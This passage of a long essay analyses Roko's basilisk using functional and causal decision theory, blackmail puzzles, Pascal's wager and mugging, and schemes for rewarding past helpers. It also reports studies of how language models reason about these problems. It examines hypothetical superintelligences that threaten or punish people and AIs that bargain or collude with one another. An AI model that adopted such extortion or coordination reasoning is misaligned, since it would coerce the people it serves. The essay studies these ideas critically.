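Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worked through a simpler example, "mechanical blackmail", in *Functional Decision Theory*. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it were published. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She doesn't want to lose the money herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she predicts perfectly. The victim gets a letter saying that the program is running.

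Causal and evidential decision theorists both pay the blackmailer, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. She wrote to them because she could predict this. Both would have been willing to pay beforehand for a device that forced them to refuse.

A functional decision theorist refuses without needing a device. She considers what would follow if her decision procedure, on seeing such a letter, produced "pay" or "refuse". The blackmailer foresees the output, and so starts the program and gets $1,000 if it is "pay", but never starts it if it is "refuse". The second result is better for her, so she refuses, and a perfect predictor never sends her a letter.

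The reasoning still holds if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the probability that she mistakes a refuser for a payer is *e*. Refusers lose 1,000,000*e* dollars on average, while payers always lose $1,000, so refusing is better when *e* is below 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so the functional agent refuses even after receiving the letter, which proves that the blackmailer misjudged her and that she is about to lose a million dollars. (In the paper, she pays at an error rate of 0.011%, apparently a slip for 0.11%.) By the same calculation, the person in our example should refuse if the AI would mistake a refuser for a complier less than 10% of the time.

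Mechanical blackmail is easier to reason about than Roko's threat because it removes two uncertainties. The program runs automatically, so the threat will certainly be carried out if the victim refuses, and the victim knows from the letter that the threat is real.

### Objections from philosophers

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explained why he had advised a philosophy journal against publishing the paper in its existing form. He also thought the theory was wrong, and he made the blackmail case as lopsided as possible. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would keep it secret. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, and you are certain you will never face anything similar again. The functional decision theorist refuses to pay, because people who refuse seldom attract blackmailers. Schwarz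 found this insane. He wrote that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," since you already have a blackmailer.

Schwarz admitted that neither side in the dispute over paying blackmailers can prove its case from neutral premises. Much depends on how one measures success. Among people already facing a blackmailer's demand, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, known refusers may do better because they receive fewer demands. Someone worrying about Roko's AI today hasn't received any demand, so Schwarz's reason for paying doesn't yet apply to them.

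Schwarz suggested that a simpler way to resist blackmail is to care about something besides the money. A proud or vengeful person may prefer ruin to letting a blackmailer win, and under causal decision theory they should then refuse. In our example, where refusing means losing 100 and giving in means losing 10, the satisfaction of defiance would have to be worth more than 90. That requires a strong preference, but people have accepted terrible punishments rather than give in.

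The same reasoning is less reassuring when applied to the AI. If it valued revenge at more than 1, it would punish refusers without needing any unusual decision theory. A known policy of refusal would then give no protection, because the AI would value the punishment for its own sake. But such an AI would hardly be the benevolent one Roko described.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) defended a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should take the best option if you know exactly what each one will bring you. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a live bomb that will burn you to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she expected you to choose the right-hand box. If she had expected you to choose the left, she would have left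 it empty. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and you are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect how anyone treats you later. Functional decision theory still implies that you should take the left-hand box.

Its defenders can argue that being the sort of agent who takes the left-hand box is the better policy on average. You almost always find the box empty and save $100, which outweighs the tiny risk of death unless you value your life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. This explains why you might want to have been such an agent, but it is little help if you are looking at the bomb. Perhaps one side is asking which commitment would have been best to make beforehand, and the other is asking what to do now.

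Under Guaranteed Payoffs, Roko's AI should also leave refusers alone, since punishing them would only lower its payoff by 1. A critic who thinks the victim should pay a blackmailer therefore has a good reason to think this AI wouldn't carry out its threat. Roko's argument requires an AI that keeps to its policy of punishing refusers even at a loss, and a person who doesn't keep to a policy of refusing.

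The defenders' other reply is that causal decision theory gives bizarre advice too. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein argue that both standard theories face fatal counterexamples. The title refers to a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had already planned to find him. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory*, Death predicts perfectly where you will be, fleeing costs $1,000, and surviving would be worth $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist keeps changing plans, since whichever city they expect to be in, the other one looks safer. If someone offers them a truly random coin for $1, one that even Death can't predict, they turn it down. They know Death will find them without it, but they treat Death's location as independent of their choice, so they act as if they already had at least an even chance of surviving.

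Another of MacAskill's objections matters more for Roko's argument. Functional decision theory works only if there is a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two calculators compute different things if the sign means the same in both places, but the same thing in different notation if the foreign sign means the opposite. Nothing inside the machines determines which meaning the sign has. If it is hard to say whether two calculators run the same algorithm, it is much harder to say whether a person who vaguely imagines a superintelligence is running any part of its algorithm.

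The theory still lacks a formal account of such links. Schwarz also pointed out that a functional decision theorist has to imagine a mathematical function giving an output it doesn't give, and that there are no good models for reasoning about mathematical impossibilities. An AI could still use a rough version of the theory, as people use rough ideas of cause and effect. But until somebody fills these gaps, the claim that an AI following a logical decision theory would punish people is partly a guess about what the finished theory would imply.

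### When a threat looks like an offer

Yudkowsky's rule is to accept acausal trades and refuse acausal blackmail. To follow it, a person has to compare each outcome with what would have happened if they had never dealt with the other party. With a superintelligence, that could mean a world where it was never built, or one where it exists but ignores what people did before it was built.

| What happens to a refuser | Compared with no AI | Compared with an AI that ignores past conduct |
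|---|---|---|
| A benevolent AI tortures them | Worse off | Worse off |
| A benevolent AI withholds a cure that it would otherwise give to everyone | No worse off | Worse off |
| A hostile AI kills them, as it would otherwise have killed everyone | Worse off | No worse off |

Roko's scenario is a threat by either standard, so people should clearly refuse under Yudkowsky's rule. The other two are harder. Suppose the cure is worth 100 to each person and the AI gives it only to people who gave up 10 to help. Helpers gain 90 and refusers gain nothing. This is a generous offer compared with a world without the AI, but compared with a world where a kind AI cures everyone, the AI is taking 100 from anyone who won't help. The payoffs are identical, yet under the rule people should help if we use the first comparison and refuse if we use the second.

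A blackmailer could also make a threat look like a favour by changing the baseline. A racketeer might smash every window in town and sell exemptions as favours. Similarly, an AI might adopt a policy of harming everyone so that sparing its helpers looked generous. One test is whether the AI would do the harm even if nobody could foresee it. If it would, for instance because it wanted the resources people live on, then sparing someone is a real concession. If the harm would leave the AI worse off and makes sense only as a way to extract help, the policy is a threat. This test seems right in principle, but it requires knowing the AI's motives, which people today don't know.

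Sometimes each side sincerely thinks the other is the bully. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different definitions of fairness from bargaining theory. Suppose they have $100 to divide and the second AI can use at most $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them $50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have got, so the first gets $66.67 and the second $33.33. If the first AI insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the second insists on the Nash solution, each sees the other's demand as extortion. Both have promised to punish extortion, so they end up fighting over a difference of $16.67.

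### Telling a threat from a bluff

Even if an AI had a reason to threaten people, it would prefer to make them believe in the punishment without carrying it out. In 2014 Yudkowsky argued that this was a serious obstacle to the basilisk. In his theory, two agents can cooperate only if each knows the other well enough to rule out a last-minute betrayal. In the basilisk's case, the "betrayal" would be not torturing anyone. His doubts had grown since 2010, and he now thought that nobody on Earth knew enough to get blackmailed this way even on purpose.

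Suppose 100 people consider the threat and 10 comply, each giving the AI 50 units of resources. An AI that punishes the other 90, using 1 unit on each, is left with 410. An AI that was bluffing keeps all 500. If people can't tell these two AIs apart, the punishment brings in no extra donors and wastes 90 units. People who realise this have less reason to comply.

Punishment is worthwhile only if people are more likely to comply with a real punisher than with a bluffer, but with these payoffs the difference can be small. If 12 people complied with the punisher and 10 with the bluffer, the punisher would get 600 − 88 = 512 and the bluffer would get 500. The objection that people predict a superintelligence imperfectly therefore works only if their guesses have almost no connection with what it will really do.

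People's ideas about a punishing AI currently come from blog posts, films and conversations with each other, so they would probably be the same whether or not the eventual AI carried out the threat.

You can sometimes predict what an agent will do without knowing how it works. For example, you can be confident that a strong chess program will beat you even if you can't predict its moves. Perhaps you can be equally confident that a superintelligence will adopt whichever policy best serves its goals. But in our example, punishment benefits the AI only if people comply, and they comply only if they expect punishment. Knowing that the AI is very good at getting what it wants therefore doesn't tell you which of the two stable outcomes will occur.

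A remark in *The Commitment Races problem* seems to contradict Yudkowsky. Kokotajlo thought that bluffing is impossible in acausal bargaining, because many others are observing your thoughts and deciding what to do on that basis. This may be true of superintelligences that can inspect each other. A future AI might learn from records that someone refused, but nobody today can look inside it to check that it would punish them. This asymmetry favours people who refuse.

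It would be strange to try to improve one's predictions anyway. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would put in so much effort just to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats. He also hinted at further obstacles but wouldn't discuss them, in case the one he had described had a flaw. Readers can't assess those, but the argument about bluffing is strong enough without them.

### How language models reason about these problems

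Today's language models offer some evidence about how future AIs might reason. Researchers often test them on Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in the closed box only if she expected you to take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since your choice can't change what is already there. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. Functional decision theory also recommends taking only the closed box.

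In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about problems of this kind. Some test a model's understanding, such as whether it knows what causal decision theory would recommend in a given case, and others test which answer the model itself prefers. More capable models tended to favour the answers that evidential decision theory recommends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported the same pattern in the company's recent models. It also reported that models understood the problems better and agreed more with evidential decision theory when they used more computation to answer.

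The original questions don't distinguish evidential from functional decision theory, so Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what functional decision theory or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that the functional and evidential answers agreed, and it always chose the shared answer. In the other 12, it thought they differed, and it chose the functional answer 10 times. The model's own preferences therefore look closer to functional than to evidential decision theory.

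One of the transcripts was about XOR blackmail, a puzzle in which a perfect predictor sends you a letter demanding money. She sends it only if either there is no scandal and you will pay, or there is a scandal and you won't. Mythos 5 considered a version in which paying cost $100 million and the scandal cost $150 million. An evidential decision theorist pays, since paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. Mythos 5 refused because paying can't change whether a scandal exists. But it also recognised the puzzle from *Functional Decision Theory* and remembered which answer the paper defends, so it may just have been giving the expected answer. It was also reasoning as the victim, so its refusal doesn't show whether it would be willing to blackmail someone else.

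The trend could also reverse. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, may push models toward causal decision theory, because many of its methods select actions that cause high reward. An AI that fully adopted causal decision theory would have no reason to punish people for what they did before it existed.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how similar another player must be before a model treats that player's choice as tied to its own. Nine models played a prisoner's dilemma in which they were told how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, and made each decision ten times. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation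 somewhere between 60% and 80%.

Of the other three models, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, often treating the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, as a causal decision theorist would. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of its decisions, at 80% similarity, then fell to zero as similarity rose further. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. The cooperators' written reasoning emphasised their own payoff and the likelihood that the other player would think the same way, and seldom mentioned the total benefit to both, so they mostly weren't cooperating out of kindness.

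Some models also treated very poor evidence as a sign of a link. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude Haiku responded to scores that were random noise. This complicates the argument about bluffing, because whether an AI carries out a threat depends on how well it thinks people can predict it, and it might be wrong about that. An AI that greatly overestimated its connection with people in the past could punish them for no benefit. But these models were reacting to a number the experimenters gave them about another player in the same game. Nobody has given an AI a comparable reason to think its decisions are tied to those of people who lived before it.

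## Which possible AI to please

If some future AI will reward or punish people for what they did before it existed, anyone who wants to please it has to work out what it would want. Roko assumed that it would want people to speed up its creation, but a different AI might punish them for doing so. Pascal's wager has the same weakness, which philosophers have debated since the eighteenth century.

### Pascal's wager

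The French mathematician Blaise Pascal left the wager among his notes for the *Pensées*, a book he never finished. He thought reason couldn't settle whether God exists, so he offered no proof and argued that believing is the better bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* gives the standard modern version:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Infinite gain | Some finite result |
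| Wager against God | Some finite result | Some finite result |

If God exists with probability *g*, wagering for God is worth *g* × ∞ plus a finite amount, and this total is infinite for any *g* above zero. Wagering against God is worth only a finite amount. Wagering for God is therefore the better choice even if you think his existence is extremely unlikely.

The infinite reward makes Pascal's argument powerful, but it also produces absurd results. The philosophers Duff and Hájek pointed out that even a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite reward is worth an infinite amount. By Pascal's arithmetic, resolving to wager for God only if your lottery ticket wins is therefore as good as wagering for God outright. So is ignoring the argument and going out for a hamburger, since there is some chance that you will end up believing anyway. Roko's Quantum Billionaire Trick, in which a donor promises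 any lottery winnings to AI research, has much the same structure.

### The many-gods objection

Pascal's table includes only one god. Denis Diderot objected in 1746, "An Imam could reason just as well this way." J. L. Mackie later added that the Anabaptists, the Mormons or the worshippers of Kali or Odin might hold the key to salvation. James Cargile showed how easy it is to invent more candidates by imagining, for every real number *x*, a god who likes contemplating *x* more than anything else. The most awkward candidate is Michael Martin's "perverse master", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* describes as a god who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

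Pascal's defenders reply that some of these gods are more probable than others. Jeff Jordan dismisses the outlandish ones because no tradition supports them. William Lycan and George Schlesinger argued that an absolutely perfect being is the simplest hypothesis and therefore the most likely. James Franklin thought that Pascal's readers in Paris around 1660 took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka answered that these readers knew about Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and Greco-Roman paganism, and could easily have imagined more.

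These replies matter only if probabilities still count when the prize is infinite. Duncan used a choice between two lottery tickets to show that they should in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*. An urn holds 999,999 black marbles and one white one. One ticket wins infinite happiness if you draw a black marble, and the other wins it if you draw the white one. Both tickets have infinite expected value, yet anyone would choose the first.

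Duncan therefore replaced infinity with *H*, a finite number as large as you like. He compared a god who saves only Christians with a god who saves only non-believers. Christian belief is the better bet when the first god's probability exceeds the second's by more than *f*/*H*, where *f* is the value of what a believer gives up in this life. Because *H* is enormous, *f*/*H* is practically zero, so the better bet depends almost entirely on which god is more likely. If the chances were 0.002% and 0.001%, belief would clearly be the better bet.

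Duncan thought that nobody could make this comparison. Scripture provides some evidence for the Christian god, though he considered it extremely weak. In the other god's favour, he found it less appalling for a god who provides too little evidence to reward people for respecting that lack than to demand belief. Both gods seemed to him so unlikely that any difference in their probabilities would be a tiny fraction of a percentage point, too small for human judgement to detect.

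### From gods to AIs

Let *p* be the chance of an AI that punishes people who did not help to build it, and *q* the chance of one that punishes people who did. Let *L* be the loss from being punished and *c* the cost of helping. A person who doesn't help loses *pL* on average. A person who helps pays *c* and loses *qL* on average. Helping therefore pays only if *pL* is greater than *c* + *qL*, or

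(*p* − *q*)*L* > *c*.

This is Duncan's condition with an AI's punishment in place of salvation. The earlier Alice and Bob example left out *q* because Bob was the only program Alice had to worry about.

Suppose that helping costs $1,000 and that punishment is as bad as losing $10 million. For *p*, take Roko's later estimate of the risk, 1 in 500, or 0.2%. The results for different values of *q* are:

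| *q* | Average loss avoided by helping | Net result of helping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | +$19,000 |
| 0.15% | $5,000 | +$4,000 |
| 0.19% | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.2% | $0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.25% | −$5,000 | −$6,000 |

To know whether to help, a person would have to tell a *q* of 0.15% from a *q* of 0.25%. Nobody can do that, because no AI has ever punished anyone for what they did before it existed, so there are no past cases from which to estimate either number.

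A harsher punishment doesn't settle whether to help. When Alice had only Bob to fear, raising *L* made it more sensible to pay. Here, if *L* rises to $10 billion, helping gains almost $5 million when *q* is 0.15% and loses just over $5 million when *q* is 0.25%. A larger *L* reduces how far *p* must exceed *q* to justify helping, but it doesn't affect which is bigger.

It might be more honest to give a range. If you can say only that *p* − *q* lies between −0.1% and +0.1%, then with the original $10 million punishment, helping is worth anything from −$11,000 to +$9,000. Hájek and Jackson discuss a similar problem for Pascal's wager in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. Hájek has argued that the wager fails if it can be rational to give God's existence a vague probability whose range includes zero.

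The cost *c* matters too. Pascal ended his argument by claiming that believers also gain in this life, because they become humble, grateful and truthful. If helping an AI were good for you anyway, *c* would be negative, and helping would be worthwhile even if *p* and *q* were equal. It is hard to believe that a large donation made out of fear would be good for the donor, but easier to believe that ordinary courtesy is good for the person who shows it.

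The formula also assumes, for simplicity, that both AIs would impose the same punishment. If their punishments differ, *pL*₁ − *qL*₂ has to exceed *c*, which means estimating two more unknown quantities.

### Four AIs with different tastes

Rivals to Roko's AI are as easy to invent as Cargile's gods. *Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* (2020) proposes a creature that tortures the close families of everyone who did not invent it. Another tortures people who did not create it and also people who helped to create the standard basilisk. Nobody has much reason to expect either of these, but some AIs with opposed tastes are less far-fetched:

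| | Person who funds faster AI development out of fear | Person who campaigns for slower development | Person who does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that rewards speed | Reward | Punishment | Punishment |
| AI that rewards caution | Punishment | Reward | Nothing |
| AI that despises flatterers | Punishment | Nothing | Nothing |
| Indifferent AI | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Roko's reason for expecting an AI to reward speed was that it could have saved more lives, or achieved more of whatever else it wanted, if it had arrived sooner. An AI that cared about people might equally conclude that those who rushed had gambled with everybody's lives. An AI that didn't care about people could also prefer caution, if a more rushed project would probably have produced a different AI instead.

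William James observed that God might not reward people who try to believe for purely mercenary reasons. A superintelligence might likewise see that a donor gave money only out of fear, and conclude that the donor would have served any other AI just as readily. It might also ignore past behavior, either because it follows causal decision theory and so gains nothing by punishing people for it, or because it has no interest in what people did before it existed.

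In this table, the campaigner for slower development does at least as well as the person who does neither, whichever AI is built, and does better than the frightened donor under two of the four AIs. That proves little, because the four AIs may not be equally likely. If the AI that rewards speed were far more probable than the others, the frightened donor would have chosen well.

A donor hoping to appease a future AI would need to know whom to fund. An AI descended from one company's models might see donations to another company as helping a rival. The Basilisk Foundation's plan to split donations three ways looks like a hedge against this risk, but each possible AI could object to the share that went elsewhere.

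### Do the possibilities cancel?

The best reply is that *p* and *q* need not be equal, since ignorance about two numbers is no reason to think they match exactly. With a $10 million punishment and a $1,000 cost, *p* only has to exceed *q* by more than 0.01 percentage points, and a worse punishment makes the required gap smaller. Someone who fears Roko's AI therefore needs only a modest reason to think it more likely than its opposites.

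*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* finds such a reason in how close the danger is to us. Pascal's gods could be anything, but a future AI would live in our universe and probably originate on this planet, perhaps within a few decades, and physical causes would connect it to the people it threatened. This is a good reason to take a future AI more seriously than a god who contemplates a number. But the same is true of an AI that rewards caution, so the argument raises *q* along with *p*.

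Self-interest seems to offer a better reason. Almost any AI would prefer to have existed, whatever its goals, and an AI that punished its own helpers would discourage people from building it. This counts strongly against an AI version of Martin's perverse master, but not against an AI that punishes people who helped a competitor or who rushed ahead in a way that made its own creation less likely, because those punishments would serve its interests just as well. The argument also doesn't apply to an AI that punished people out of resentment, since it would not be trying to influence anyone.

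Roko's version is also much more famous than its rivals. An AI that wanted to influence people in the past might choose a threat they had heard of, much as Jordan would favour gods with a tradition behind them. However, fame has little to do with which AI people will build. It hasn't made the threat effective either, since nobody is known to have donated out of fear.

The same essay reports an objection from the Less Wrong user Interstice, who expected so many possible AIs to compete for influence over humans that nobody could make an informed choice to obey any one of them. The others would also have a reason to commit to punishing anyone who obeyed one. The essay answers that agents clever enough to compete like this could also cooperate, and would gain more by doing so. That may be right, but they might agree to punish nobody. The essay takes seriously the possibility that superintelligences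 would share a norm against harming others, though it also raises the fear that this norm might not protect humans.

Duncan's moral argument also has a counterpart here, and it favours *q*. Roko's AI would torture people for giving too little to a good cause, whereas an AI that punished recklessness would be punishing something many people consider wrong. Among AIs with roughly human values, the one that punishes recklessness seems more likely to me, but how much weight this deserves depends on how many possible AIs have such values.

 

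### Pascal's mugging

If *L* is large enough, even a very slight reason to think *p* is greater than *q* seems to justify helping. Yudkowsky described the general problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), three years before Roko's post. In his example, a stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless given five dollars. The arrows are a compact way of writing very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The mugger's number is far larger still.

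The threat exploits the common rule of assigning lower probabilities to hypotheses with longer descriptions. The mugger can describe an unimaginable number of deaths in one sentence, so the probability shrinks far more slowly than the number grows. The expected number of deaths is then so large that you should apparently hand over the money. Yudkowsky would have questioned his own grasp of rationality before paying, but he had no satisfactory solution, and he worried that an AI might follow the arithmetic literally.

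He thought the many-gods objection dealt easily with Pascal's original wager, because infinite values are all the same size and arguably cancel. With finite stakes, tiny differences in probability remain, and they can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) replaced the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days on average, 99 more than the wallet, so Pascal hands it over. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that a commitment to ignore blackmail protects against Yudkowsky's mugger but not Bostrom's.

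*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* rejects the comparison with mugging because a superintelligence is much more likely than a magician from outside the Matrix. That is true, but the mugger has said what he wants. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that paying him is therefore slightly safer than refusing, since people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A future AI hasn't said what it wants, so the frightened donor lacks even this slight evidence about which conduct it would punish.

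Philosophers have proposed several ways to justify keeping the wallet. One is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. If nothing could be worse for you than losing $1 billion, paying $1,000 would make sense only if *p* − *q* were above one in a million. But when a catastrophe is already close to the limit, making it much worse hardly counts. The limit also doesn't change the earlier calculations, in which the punishment was only as bad as losing $10 million.

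Another way is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, as Nicholas Smith recommends. The threshold is hard to set, and you can divide any large risk into negligible pieces. A mugger who is about to knock you out has almost no chance of doing it in any particular quadrillionth of a second, but you should still step back. Hájek and Jackson also report Petra Kosonen's argument that people who ignore small chances will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money. For someone deciding whether to appease an AI, the small number may be the difference *p* − *q* rather than *p* or *q* itself. If *p* is 1 in 500 and *q* is 1 in 501, neither is small enough to ignore, although they differ by only about 1 in 250,000.

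A few philosophers accept the arithmetic. Hájek and Jackson call this view fanaticism. It holds that for any sure benefit and any chance above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. A fanatic might give up saving 1,000 lives for certain to take a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a billion, which saves 100,000 on average. Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism on the grounds that rejecting it has even stranger consequences. But a fanatic still wouldn't know whether to help Roko's AI, because they would have to treat whether *p* is greater than *q* as one of the most important facts in the world and would have no good way to discover it.

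Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, offer a reply that fits appeasement better. The mugger points to the remote possibility that Pascal will get a fantastic reward for giving up his wallet. Pascal should also consider the remote possibility that someone will reward him just as generously for keeping it. If he has no reason to think one is more likely than the other, he can ignore both. Hiller and Hasan add that the mugger's demand is evidence against his story, since anyone with such powers would have little need for a wallet.

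This doesn't allow people to ignore every small risk. Driving a car is slightly more likely to harm the climate than to help it, so a driver can't appeal to symmetry. Similarly, stepping away from a mugger who might hit you is more likely to help than to hurt. Someone who wants to appease a future AI would have to show that their case is more like these than like the magic wallet, and the reasons offered so far don't show this.

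### The basilisk as implicit religion

Beth Singler, an anthropologist then at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion, studied the basilisk's resemblance to Pascal's wager to learn about the people who discuss it. She announced the research in a blog post, *dont read this post* (2016). In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, she traced the thought experiment's debt to older religious arguments and treated the expectation of a superintelligence with its own will as an example of implicit religion, roughly, religious patterns in a setting that people regard as secular. Members of the community discussing the basilisk wanted to perfect human rationality and looked down on religion, yet they had returned to religious themes.

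The comparison helps explain why the story is so easy to follow and to fear. It has an all-powerful judge, a demand for sacrifice, and a hell for people who knew what they should do and didn't do it. Religious habits of thought may also explain why so many retellings include only one AI. People who grew up with the choice between God and no God can easily see the question as a choice between the basilisk and no basilisk, and overlook other possible AIs.

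The comparison with Pascal's wager is less useful for judging whether the argument is sound. An argument can resemble a religious one and still be correct, and the many-AIs objection doesn't depend on the comparison. The two cases also differ in an important way, because betting on Pascal's God has no effect on whether he exists, whereas people will decide which AIs to build. Roko wanted them to use that power to avoid building the AI he feared, an option that Pascal's gambler doesn't have.

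The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* goes further than Singler by calling Roko and Way of the Future, a church devoted to AI, "literal" examples of formal religious belief, though it anticipates that readers may object. The objection seems right for Roko. He came to regret his interest in these ideas, and most respondents to the 2016 survey had never felt anxious about the basilisk. Singler's more cautious term suits them better because it can describe a story's form without implying that the people who tell it are believers.

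## Hoping for reward instead of fearing punishment

A future AI, or the people in charge of one, might reward people who behaved well before it existed. Anyone who expected this would have a reason to behave well now, even without a threat of punishment.

Decision theorists study a small version of the problem in Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert. She reads faces extremely well, and she will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her from a cash machine when they arrive. A causal decision theorist would have no reason to pay once he had reached town, and the driver can see this, so she leaves without him. Someone who follows a logical decision theory would pay, so he gets the ride. In the hopeful argument, living people are the driver and the AI is the hitchhiker.

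The argument has five premises:

1. Some future AI, or whoever controls it, will have plenty to give away.
2. What people do now affects whether it comes to exist, or how well things go for it.
3. It will find out who helped, and those people will still be around to collect.
4. It will pay them, although their help is already in the past.
5. People today can predict this well enough to act on it.

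An AI with something like human decency might pay out of gratitude, in which case the fourth premise needs no unusual decision theory.

### What a promise changes

In the earlier example of a threat, helping left a person 10 worse off and the AI 50 better off. Suppose the AI now gives each helper 20, which leaves the AI 20 worse off.

| | Person helps | Person does not help |
|---|---|---|
| AI repays helpers | Person +10, AI +30 | Person 0, AI 0 |
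| AI repays nobody | Person −10, AI +50 | Person 0, AI 0 |

Both sides gain if the person helps and the AI rewards them. A person who declines gets a payoff of 0, the same as if the AI had never made the offer, so the case for refusing blackmail doesn't apply.

But a threat that works never has to be carried out, whereas a promise that works requires the AI to reward every helper. The AI would gain 20 by breaking its promise but only 1 by letting a refuser off. The objection that the AI has no reason to follow through is therefore stronger than it was against Roko, and so is the objection about bluffing. With these payoffs, a person should help only if they think the chance of being rewarded is above one half. A bigger reward lowers that threshold, which brings back the problem of Bostrom's mugger, who could always promise more.

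It is also unclear which AI to please, though a wrong choice does less harm. Someone who helps the wrong AI loses 10 and may miss a reward from another. They face torture only if some AI also punishes people.

A kind AI raises a different problem, because it might look after everybody, including people who did nothing, and then nobody would gain anything extra by helping it.

### Dividing up the future

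Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, considered how humanity should divide its resources after a technological singularity, a period of extremely rapid change driven by AI, if that goes well. His first answer was to ask an aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals are good for people. But he thought the question was worth discussing now, because the rule that people expect will affect how they behave beforehand. It can do so only if they are already thinking about it. He compared four rules:

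| Rule | What it encourages beforehand | Hubinger's worry |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in proportion to the resources people control, including AIs | Gaining control of AIs instead of making them safe | The winners may do nothing good with their shares |
| Equal shares for everyone alive | Spreading one's ideals and creating more people who hold them | People alive now would rule over everyone who came later |
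| Whatever does the most good, with no preference for people alive now | Nothing, good or bad | People alive now might not agree to it |
| Shares in proportion to the good that people did earlier | Doing good | Past benefactors may not go on doing good |

Hubinger favoured some mixture of the last two. He advised people who care about their own share to first make sure that AI doesn't kill or disempower everyone, and then to bet on the fourth rule rather than the first two, which would require an AI aligned in only some respects.

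This hope is more respectable than the donor's or the polite user's. The AI rewards people for doing good in the world, so they can earn the reward without guessing what it likes or flattering it.

Several people objected. One defended equal shares and saw nothing wrong with people alive now following their own preferences. Utilitarians who wanted to provide for future generations, this person argued, could use their own shares. Another thought the third rule did create an incentive to stop anyone from adopting it, since the most efficient use of resources might involve taking existing people apart.

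The same critic found a serious flaw in the fourth rule. Suppose you can choose between two plans. Under the first, there is a 90% chance that everyone dies and a 10% chance that you save the world. Under the second, there is an 85% chance that everyone dies and a 15% chance that someone else saves the world. The second plan is better for humanity, but only the first can earn you a hero's share. If the first plan fails, nobody will be left to hold you responsible. A selfish person would choose it if they valued being the hero more than one and a half times as much as merely surviving.

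To remove this temptation, the AI would have to judge people by the risks they took rather than by how things turned out. The critic also thought that perfect incentives would require punishing the reckless, perhaps in something like hell, because otherwise the worst anyone could get would be nothing. Rewards alone might therefore lead back to a version of the basilisk. The critic suggested capping rewards at a fairly low level instead, so that saving the world earned little more than being unusually helpful.

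Someone else proposed starting everyone with one share and reducing it toward zero for those who endangered the world. A person whose actions destroyed two thirds of possible timelines would keep a third of a share. The critic replied that AI risk isn't spread across timelines this way. If you think a plan has an 80% chance of killing everyone, that's probably because you don't know whether its method works. If the method does work, it works in nearly all timelines, so someone who gambled on it and got lucky would keep almost a full share.

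### Earning a share by slowing AI down

Tamsin Leake, who also writes about AI safety, suggested that helping to slow AI progress is probably the best way to earn a share. Leake reasoned that if things go well, it will be because somebody had time to solve the alignment problem, and that person will owe something to whoever helped slow AI down. Leake expected a kind of handshake, in which whoever wins gives some weight to the goals of those who helped. In the popular version of Roko's basilisk, people are supposed to speed AI up instead.

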